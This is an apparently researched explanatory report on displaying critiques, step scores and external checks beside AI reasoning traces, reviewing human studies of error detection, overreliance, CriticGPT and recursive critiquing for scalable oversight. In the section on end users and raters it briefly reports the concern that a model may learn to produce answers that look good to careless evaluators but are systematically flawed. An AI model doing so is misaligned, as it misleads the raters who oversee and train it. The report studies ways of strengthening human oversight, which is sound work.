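# Showing users automated critiques and step checks beside an AI model's reasoning

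## What are critiques and step checks, and why show them to users?

Many AI models work through a hard question line by line in writing before they answer it. Some interfaces let users read this text, and a few also show critiques and step checks beside it. These are second judgments of the model's work, such as a comment on a doubtful line, a score for each line, or the result of a calculation. People often cannot tell whether a model's answer is right, and these checks are meant to point them to the weak spot so they can find out without redoing the problem.

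The *solver* is the model whose answer the user is reading. Its *reasoning trace* is its intermediate text, and a *step* is a part of the trace that a reader can judge on its own, usually a sentence, an equation or an inference. A *checker* provides a second judgment of the solver's work. It may be a *critic model*, which writes comments on possible errors, a *process reward model* (PRM), which gives each step a number, or an *external check*, such as a calculator, a program run, a search or a proof checker, which doesn't depend on a model's opinion. A *flag* is a visible mark that indicates that a step may be wrong.

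A trace does not record the model's computation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite earlier work in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to that of its answer. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what looks like a summary of the trace, not the trace itself. So a checker can judge the argument but cannot certify how the model reached its answer, and a reader cannot look up a step that the summary left out.

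### One bicycle, three checkers

A shop sells a $240 bicycle at 15% off and then adds 8% tax. What does the customer pay? Suppose the solver writes the four steps below. The scores and comments are invented to show what a PRM and a critic model produce when they work well.

| Step | Solver's text | Calculator | Step score | Critic's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The discount is 0.15 × 240 = 36 | pass | 0.98 | none |
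| 2 | The price is 240 − 36 = 204 | pass | 0.97 | none |
| 3 | The tax is 0.08 × 240 = 19.20 | pass | 0.12 | "The tax applies to the sale price of 204, so it should be 16.32." |
| 4 | The total is 204 + 19.20 = 223.20 | pass | 0.09 | "This carries over the wrong tax. The total should be 220.32." |

The calculator passes every line, because 0.08 × 240 is 19.20. The mistake is in the premise that 240 is the amount to tax, and a calculator checks only the arithmetic. A program that recalculated the total from the original problem would return 220.32, unless whoever turned the problem into code had misread it in the same way. With only the calculator's checks, the customer sees four ticks beside an answer that is 2.88 dollars too high.

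The meaning of a step score depends on the kind of PRM that produced it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define a PRM as a model of whether a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. On that definition, 0.12 beside step 3 means a 12% chance that the step is correct. But they add that other researchers use the same name for models that estimate the chance of a right final answer, and that the difference comes from how developers train the models. If solvers often make mistakes at the later tax line, a PRM of the second kind might give step 2 a score of 0.6, and the reader would think the model doubted 240 − 36 = 204, which is correct.

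It is less clear whether step 4 is an error, because its arithmetic is correct but its input is wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They argue that later steps inherit the error, and that whether each of those is "correct" no longer has a clear answer. They therefore label the stretch of the trace from the beginning through each step, using 0 if the stretch contains no error and 1 if it does. The bicycle example gets 0, 0, 1, 1. After the first 1, every later label is also 1. The whole trace is wrong if any label is 1, and the checker's job is to find the first 1. Researchers commonly test PRMs this way, so a checker that identifies step 3 as the first error succeeds regardless of how it labels step 4.

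A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a flag on a correct step, such as a comment objecting to the 204 in step 2. A *miss* is an incorrect step that the checker leaves unflagged or marks as correct, such as step 3, which the calculator ticked. The critic's comment at least gives a reason, which the customer can check against the wording of the problem. But the comment is still a model's opinion, and a critic model can object just as fluently to a correct step.

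### What readers do with a bare trace

Someone who knows how sales tax works might catch the error in step 3 without help. *Error detection* means noticing that a trace contains an error, and *error localization* means identifying the step that contains it. A customer who feels that 223.20 is a bit high has detected the error but not localized it.

The layout of a trace may make both tasks easier or harder. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited through class announcements at their university. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the traces for problems in arithmetic, factual lookup and logic. The researchers planted a single error in some of them, either a wrong calculation or a wrong premise (such as the bicycle's step 3). Each participant looked for errors in six versions of one problem,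 some sound and some flawed, and picked a favourite format at the end of the session. In this table, a false alarm means that a reader saw an error in a sound trace.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote over several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
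| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants' favourite format, which gives a plan and then the solution, produced more than twice as many false alarms as the plain chain, and participants were much worse at locating errors in it. The subproblem format had more mixed results. More participants chose it than any other format for making errors easy to locate, and they did locate them, but they also saw the most errors that were not there.

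These percentages are rough. Fifty people each judged one trace per format, and those traces were divided between sound and flawed, so a single answer can move a rate by about four points. The 95.5% is also probably higher than ordinary users would achieve, because they wouldn't have just read a sound version of the same problem to compare with the flawed one, as a participant might have. I think the gap between liking a format and checking well with it should still carry over to ordinary users, since every format had the same advantage.

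In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether seeing an AI's reasoning trace helps people get the right answer. They recruited 559 US adults through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid study participants, to solve ten logic problems with a chatbot. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the researchers chose ones on which the AI alone scored exactly 5 out of 10. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer, and the third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

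| Display | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |
| Summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |

Every group overestimated its performance, and within each group people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. The writing style of the model used for the full-trace group may partly explain that group's low score. GPT-5 does not expose its full traces, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group alone. The comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale but did not improve scores. In written comments, about a fifth of the full-trace group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's, while over a third mostly accepted what the AI gave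 them.

Seeing a reasoning trace can make readers more likely to agree with an AI even when they have reason to doubt it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, yet they agreed with it 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning and 77.3% when they saw none. More capable models don't seem to solve the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) finds that, across seven models, scale and further training made answers more accurate but justifications no easier to check, particularly for wrong answers.

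The argument for adding a checker is that a fluent reasoning trace looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, while a checker's flags can differ between the two. Fernandes and colleagues left open whether readers make good use of that difference. They propose a follow-up study that includes some problems where a calculator, a software test or a search would settle the answer in one click.

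### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. *Overreliance* means following AI output when it is wrong, as the customer who pays 223.20 does. *Underreliance* means rejecting AI output when it is right, as a customer who refuses a correct 220.32 would.

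*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more strictly, counting only cases where a person first had the right answer, then saw wrong advice and switched. A customer who accepted 223.20 without ever working out the price would not count, so overreliance rates from the two definitions are not comparable.

Knowing how often people follow an AI is not much use by itself. Suppose an AI gives three answers, two right and one wrong, and a person follows two of them. They get all three right if they reject the wrong answer, but only one if they reject a right answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) similarly shows that people who follow a 66.7%-accurate AI 66.7% of the time can score anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

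Overall accuracy can also hide differences in which answers users accept. Palod and colleagues had high-school graduates, 25 per display, judge an AI's answers to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, and made half of those answers wrong. Participants who saw a full trace and those who saw arguments for and against the answer both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. But the trace group accepted more of the right answers (75.0% against 67.7%) and more of the wrong ones (54.0% against 46.9%). With groups this small, these seven-point gaps are suggestive at best.

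*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger dataset, with judgments from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. In one form of help, an AI split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the roughly 63% of items where the AI was right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items where it was wrong. The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole change. The drop still matters because *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, depends on people correcting the AI's mistakes.

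Gadetsky and colleagues report a checker's accuracy separately on flawed and sound reasoning traces, then combine the two with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either accuracy is low. A checker that never flags an error scores 100% on sound traces, 0% on flawed ones and 0 overall.

### End users and raters

End users read a trace because they want the answer, while raters are paid to judge it, and developers use those judgments to train, evaluate and monitor models. Written critiques began largely as a tool for raters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) explains why: if evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to produce solutions that look good to them but are systematically flawed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, tested its critic model with contractors who did this kind of rating work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain,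 Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls the general approach "rater assistance".

Most experiments on critiques and step checks have tested people as raters. Raters differ from users more in their task than in who they are. Jain and colleagues recruited raters from Prolific, and Fernandes and colleagues used the same site to recruit people who were solving problems of their own. Expertise does not clearly separate the two groups either, since 20 of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

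How people use these displays depends on their task, though. Palod and colleagues paid raters 25 cents for each correct judgment and deliberately kept the AI at 50% accuracy, because with a nearly perfect AI, misplaced trust would be rare and every display would seem to work well. Someone pricing a bicycle gets no bonus for finding the error in step 3 and has usually seen the assistant do such calculations correctly. That person will probably look less closely at a flag than a rater would, and may not open the trace at all. There is little evidence on how often users open traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine people said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had picked all nine for their long experience with reasoning models.

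## How can a check be shown beside the reasoning?

Suppose a critic model flags that tax is applied to the wrong price in step 3 of the bicycle problem. A *displayed* check shows the critic's comment next to the step and leaves the customer to judge it. An *absorbed* check uses the comment to rewrite the trace before delivery, so the customer sees only the solution ending in 220.32, not the earlier draft ending in 223.20.

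Revising the reasoning to follow the critic's comments, instead of displaying them, saves the customer work when the critic is right. But if the critic has misread the problem, the revision may replace a correct line, and the customer has no way of knowing. The customer could have rejected the comment if it had been displayed.

### Microsoft's Researcher does both

Copilot Researcher is Microsoft's agent for writing long reports from web pages and a company's own documents. A Microsoft help page explains that in Critique mode, GPT drafts the report and Claude revises it. According to the launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the reviewing model checks for reliable sources, full coverage of the request and a citation for every key claim, then writes the improved report that the user receives. Neither description mentions a way to read the reviewer's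 objections.

Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than single-model Researcher on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the grader. So the check seems to improve the reports. But a user reading a report can't tell which claims the reviewer corrected.

The other mode, Model Council, sends the same question to GPT and Claude, and Microsoft shows the user both reports in full. A judge model adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what only one of them found. For the bicycle, the customer might see two totals and a note that the reports tax different prices, which would point to the error. This only works for mistakes that the two models don't share. If both tax the full $240, the summary will list the tax as a point of agreement.

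Both modes entered preview in March 2026 for customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Microsoft (2026) first planned Critique's general release for July, but a later roadmap entry, Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026), gives December. In April, the entry for Council, Microsoft's *RM553213* (2026), also gave July, but in August the help page still listed Council as available only to Frontier members.

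Companies have a commercial reason to use checks to change an answer instead of showing the checks to users. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 people answers in which the less factual parts were highlighted, removed or made vague, or in which the factual parts were highlighted instead. Removing the less factual parts or making them vague produced more trust than either kind of highlighting, and people thought the answers were just as good. This result is about trust, though, and readers can't check a doubtful part they never see.

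### Marking a word, a step or the answer

In the bicycle example, a flag could sit on the number 240, on all of step 3, or on the final answer. A flag on 240 takes the customer to the wrong premise, but the checker has to identify which number is at fault. A flag on 223.20 helps the customer detect the error but not locate it. Some errors have no word to flag. If the solver had forgotten the tax, every line it wrote would be correct, and the flag would have to go on the answer or in a gap between lines.

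*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of marking styles. Its 104 participants, all employees of one multinational technology company, saw a question about Beyoncé's films, an answer that was about half wrong, and a Wikipedia paragraph with the facts. Six versions of the answer had factuality scores, which run from 0 to 1 and indicate how well each piece of the answer matches the paragraph. Participants rated each version on seven-point scales. Asterisks mark ease ratings that differ significantly from the unmarked answer's.

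| Display | Trust in the model | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Colour on every phrase | 3.31 | 4.74* |
| Colour on low-scoring phrases only | 3.22 | 4.53 |
| Number and underline on every phrase | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Colour on every word | 3.62 | 4.72* |
| Colour on low-scoring words only | 3.49 | 4.88* |
| Number and underline on every word | 3.54 | 4.32 |

Colour made the answer seem easier to judge in three of the four versions that used it, while numbers made no clear difference. The six marked versions did not differ significantly, so the ratings don't show whether words or phrases are the better unit. When asked directly, 52.9% of participants preferred phrases and 26.9% preferred words.

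All six versions significantly raised trust in a model that had just got half its answer wrong. The rise came from the 87 people who had already doubted the unmarked answer. The other 17 had thought it fairly accurate, and they trusted the model less once they saw the marks. That looks like a sensible response to marks that were always right. They were right because the researchers wrote both the answer and its scores by hand. The researchers also showed everyone the unmarked version first. Because they never asked participants to judge the answer's accuracy with the marks on screen, the study measures how checking felt but not how well people did it.

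*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 208 participants in two experiments, again reported that people preferred colour on every phrase and found accuracy easier to check that way than with no marks.

### Verdicts, numbers, colours, comments and evidence

A check can present the same doubt about step 3 in several ways, and each requires different work from the customer. The entries below are invented.

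| Form | What appears at step 3 | What the customer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A red cross | What is wrong, if anything |
| Number | 0.12 | What the number measures and how low is too low |
| Colour | A red background | Where the developers drew the line between red and green |
| Comment | "The tax applies to the sale price of 204." | Whether that is true |
| Evidence | A passage from the local tax rules on discounts | Whether the passage covers this sale |

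Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users of AI chatbots, aged 16 to 29, about confidence marks on whole answers. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Most participants still preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low".

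The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly one chatbot answer each, about gardening, maths or medicine. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or nothing. The marks had a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In everyday use people often don't learn this, and the customer who pays 223.20 may never find out, so the mark may do no more than slightly change their first impression of the chatbot.

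Colour can also show degrees of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), a solver highlights facts in the question and the places where its reasoning uses them. *HoT* also used a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate each highlight as low, medium or high confidence, and suggested fading those with lower ratings. In wrong answers, 13.8% of highlights got a low rating, against 6.0% in right answers, but 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers still got a high rating. The second model checked whether each highlighted fact mattered and matched the question. The 240 in step 3 could pass both checks, since the price matters and the question gives it as $240.

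Showing evidence lets readers check a claim themselves, but it gives them more to read. When Do and colleagues linked the Beyoncé answer to the source paragraph, using reference numbers or highlighted passages, participants' trust rose, but their rating of how easily they could judge accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.81. Some said the marks overwhelmed or distracted them. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the relevant excerpt in a drop-down beside the claim so they wouldn't have to search for it.

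### Does better wording help?

If marks take effort to read, a developer might try to make the reasoning itself clearer, or make it sound less sure when the model is less sure. *Justified or Just Convincing?* tests both ideas by measuring *error verifiability*, or how well a justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

A rater first judges an answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the rater accepted (TP), right answers that the rater rejected (FN), wrong answers that the rater rejected (TN) and wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP). The researchers then measure how often judgments made with the justification are correct in each group, and average the four rates:

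v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) / 4

If a solver is right 90% of the time, a rater that accepts every answer has an ordinary accuracy of 90%. But the rater is always correct on the two groups of right answers and never correct on the two groups of wrong ones, so v_bal is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5, no better than guessing.

The researchers rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style and in simpler language. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the bicycle one, every rewrite lowered v_bal for all three solvers, by 0.015 to 0.080. Results on the other question sets were small or mixed. Next, they made the solver's least confident answers sound unsure. The gain was typically below 0.02, and hedging every answer or none usually worked best, because the solvers' confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong.

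Adding information did help. For maths problems, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and wrote any disagreements into the text, which raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and the doubtful ones were noted in the rewritten text, which raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086. At step 3, "other solutions tax 204 here" helps the customer judge the figure, but "the tax is probably 19.20" does not.

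The raters in these tests were three small language models. Raters of this kind agreed moderately with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. No one has yet tested whether the rewrites would help or hinder people, but the result is a reason to prefer a comment with new information over a change of tone.

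### Which steps to mark, and when

Marking every step implies a judgment about each one. The calculator's tick beside step 3 covers only the arithmetic, but a customer may well read it as approval of the whole line. Warren and colleagues asked interviewees to imagine an AI showing low confidence in a right answer or high confidence in a wrong one. They found the first confusing but acceptable and the second much worse. A 17-year-old said of the second, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

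Marking only suspect steps avoids false approval, but a blank can mean either that the checker found no problem or that it didn't check the step. A small "checked" or "not checked" label would fix that. The cut-off for flagging a step also matters. The invented scores for the bicycle were 0.12 for step 3 and 0.09 for step 4. A cut-off of 0.5 flags both steps, but a cut-off of 0.1 flags only step 4, so the customer looks for a mistake in 204 + 19.20, which is added correctly. It would be clearer to flag the first error and show that later steps depend on it.

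Marks can appear while the trace is being written, after it, or when the user asks. Marks shown during writing let the user stop the solver before it builds on a bad premise, but they appear before the user can form a view. Marks on request keep the screen clear, but users may never request them. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, only 14 people said they always verified answers, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to verify them. One interviewee said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush. Request-only marks are therefore a poor choice for serious errors, which a hurried user most needs to see.

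### Letting the user disagree

A critic that wrongly flags step 2 should not be able to change the answer on its own. The user should be able to dismiss the flag, and the solver should continue from the user's decision.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a prototype that shows checks beside the reasoning for decisions based on long reports. It lays out the reasoning as editable elements, such as the goal, the assumptions, the options and the implications. Each element has a strip of nine icons for standards such as clarity, accuracy, logic and fairness. An icon is green if the content meets the standard, yellow for a minor issue and red for a major one. Hovering over an icon shows a comment, and the user can ask for an automatic fix, compare it with the original and accept or reject it. The system then grades its own fix, so a new green icon is not an independent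 check.

Criticality also searches the report for evidence on each claim and labels what it finds as supporting, neutral or contradictory. A coloured bar shows the balance, from strong support to strong contradiction, and each piece of evidence links to its place in the report. If a claim has contradicting evidence or too little support, the system fades it and switches it off, and later elements use only the claims that are switched on. In the researchers' example, a student is planning his career, and the system switches off an assumption about how quickly he can master technical skills. He reads the evidence, decides that his situation is different and switches the assumption back on.

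This gives a flag more power than a comment in the margin would have. If the evidence search makes a mistake, a sound assumption drops out of the reasoning unless the user notices that it has faded. But the design reflects interviews the researchers held beforehand with five professionals. All five wanted the assessments inside each element, not in a separate panel, and four preferred a concrete suggestion to a question.

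Thirteen people then made two decisions from documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which tool was used judged the Criticality rationales better. Participants could also steer and repair the reasoning as it progressed, and often preferred Criticality. But better rationales don't show that people caught more of the AI's errors. The tools also differed in much more than their checks, since Criticality added editable steps, links to evidence and a table for comparing options.

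The way reasoning is presented can greatly affect how well people find errors in it, even without a checker. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 US undergraduates. Those who saw the reasoning as an interactive graph located 85.2% of faulty steps, against 66.1% for those who saw plain text. The graph version also had colour-coded variables, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps, any of which may have contributed. A test of a checker must therefore keep the presentation the same with and without the checker's marks. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so the students had far more reason to suspect an error than people usually do when they use a model.

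## Do written critiques help people find more errors?

In several experiments, people who received a model's critiques reported more flaws than people who worked alone. But most participants were paid raters or programmers, and researchers usually counted the flaws they listed. There is less evidence on whether critiques help people decide if an answer is right, and that evidence is less encouraging.

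### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

To train a critic, developers need to know which critiques are good. A rater who can't find a bug can't tell which of two critiques found it. OpenAI's solution was to plant bugs and keep a record of them. *CriticGPT*, its 2024 critic model, belongs to the GPT-4 family and comments on Python code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes the training:

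1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the planted bug, misses anything severe or invents problems, and on its overall quality.
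3. OpenAI trains a *reward model* to predict the overall ratings. It can then score any new critique without a contractor.
4. OpenAI adjusts the critic through reinforcement learning, so that it writes critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In one example, the original code makes several separate lists. The contractor's version makes one list and refers to it several times, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them. A contractor who has just inserted that bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it.

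Planting bugs gave contractors a known bug to refer to, which helped them agree more often about which critique was better. Critics trained without planted bugs also did much worse in automated tests. But planted bugs are harder to spot and more severe than the ones raters had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output. Most of the training code also contained a planted bug, so CriticGPT got little practice at not criticizing correct code.

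### How many comments should a critic make?

CriticGPT quotes a passage of code, called a highlight, and comments on it. A critique with more highlights is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI's researchers control this trade-off with a search. They force the critic to start a highlight, sample four continuations and keep the two with the highest reward. They then force another highlight in each of those two and repeat. After four rounds they have 28 critiques of different lengths and choose the one with the highest value of

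reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward of 1.6 and one with five highlights has a reward of 1.2. Each critique's score is its reward plus the length modifier times its number of highlights. With a modifier of 0.1, the short critique scores higher, at 1.8 to 1.7. With a modifier of 0.2, the long one scores higher, at 2.2 to 2.0. Developers can therefore adjust the modifier to choose between more missed bugs and more invented ones without retraining the critic. The setting in OpenAI's main tests produced four highlights on average.

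The researchers don't know which balance is best for raters. A user who can't check the comments probably needs a shorter critique than a contractor who can. For example, in one published critique, CriticGPT reviewed a function ChatGPT had written to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name could pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also warned that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities. The researchers say CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other comments, but a user who doesn't program couldn't easily tell which warning mattered.

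### What raters did with the critiques

The first large test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (June 2022), used a model that learned to write critiques by imitating ones written by people. Raters received a long passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by its own estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt one with a click. Some summaries came from the same model and others from people. Some of those people deliberately hid a flaw in their summary and later judged which of the raters' criticisms were valid.

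| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the critiques helped. Raters listed more criticisms, and about the same share of them were valid, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. But they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the extra criticisms were about minor problems.

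Assisted raters also seem to have searched less on their own. They adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unassisted raters found in total, but their overall count was only about 50% higher, so they must have written only about half as many criticisms from scratch as unassisted raters did. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

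Summaries are also fairly easy to check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluating one takes about ten minutes and isn't difficult for people. A rater can check a comment such as "the summary leaves out the setting" against the passage on the screen.

The 2024 human tests of CriticGPT were harder. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. They could run it and consult reference manuals. In the team condition, the contractor's form already contained CriticGPT's critique. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments, and less often edited them or added their own. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them. This table covers bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output.

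| Critique written by | Coverage of severe problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks | Preferred to a person's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| Person with CriticGPT | Similar to CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone | Similar to the team | Most | 62.8% |

The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. Working with CriticGPT, they did not add to its coverage of errors, but the team made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did alone. OpenAI's researchers found that the team balanced coverage against false claims better than CriticGPT could by changing its length setting.

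OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help, not how often anyone correctly decided whether the code worked. The post also says that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing invented bugs.

Another test used ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers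 that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, the result suggests that a critic can direct people to answers that deserve a second look.

### Readers look where the critique points

A critique can also draw people's attention away from errors it misses. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers with professional experience to review short programs containing planted problems. They compared 24 reviews written from scratch, 24 that started from a GPT-4 review, and 24 that started from a review listing every planted problem. They told developers that this complete review was also AI-generated.

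Developers who started from the GPT-4 review reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added little. These developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, and independent programmers rated GPT-4's extra issues as less severe than the planted ones.

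Developers who started from GPT-4's review also covered less of the code. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. With the complete review, developers usually reported every planted problem, so a very good critique can help a lot. The complete review didn't save time, though, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted their own comments.

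If several people read the same critique, their opinions may become more alike. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Reviewers who rely on one critique can all miss the same flaw, but closer agreement could also mean better judgment, and one paper can't establish a pattern.

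### Do critiques of critiques help?

If a critique is hard to judge, a second critique might point out what is wrong with the first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates, most of whom worked full-time as data annotators. In their study, a critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, compares the reasoning and then answers the question, so a critique covers more than a comment on a single step would. To write a critique of critiques, a critic does the same after also reading two critiques of those answers.

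In the first tests, people wrote all the answers and critiques. Each test had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each stage. On a set of school-leaving maths questions, people got 66.29% right working alone, 82.50% after reading two answers, and 90.62% after also reading two critiques. Some of that rise reflects the extra work that had gone into each question. At similar total effort, the advantage of critiques of critiques over a majority vote among ordinary critiques ranged from zero to four percentage points across five tests, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 64.

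The researchers then used answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models on maths and English questions that were hard for the participants. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions and model | AI's own answers | Person, after two AI answers | Person, after two AI critiques as well | Person, after critiques of those critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B model | 46.09 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 |
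| Maths, 72B model | 63.28 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 |
| English, 7B model | 52.34 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 |
| English, 72B model | 65.62 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 |

In the first row, people were more accurate than the AI before they read any AI-written critiques. Adding the critiques raised their accuracy from 53.12% to 56.25%, which is two more right answers if these tests also had 64 questions. On the same assumption, people in the other rows got one more, five more and two fewer answers right. Confidence in the first row rose from 2.58 to 3.16 out of 5, a large increase given only two more right answers. The third layer of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four rows.

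The experiment shows that people can sometimes answer more questions correctly than a model does by comparing two of its answers, but it gives only weak evidence that AI-written critiques help further. The researchers also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the experiment didn't include consistent mistakes, which a second answer from the same model wouldn't expose.

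Models still had trouble with shared mistakes on the remaining questions. When Wen and colleagues gave a 14B Qwen2.5 critic two wrong answers, its own answer was right only 1.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% when one of the two was right.

### Newer critics, but few new tests with readers

The 2022 and 2024 results are out of date as measures of what critics can do, since today's models can find bugs that CriticGPT would have missed. Few experiments so far have given people critiques from current models and scored those people's judgments against a known answer. Most of the newer studies examine the critiques themselves or how professionals respond to them.

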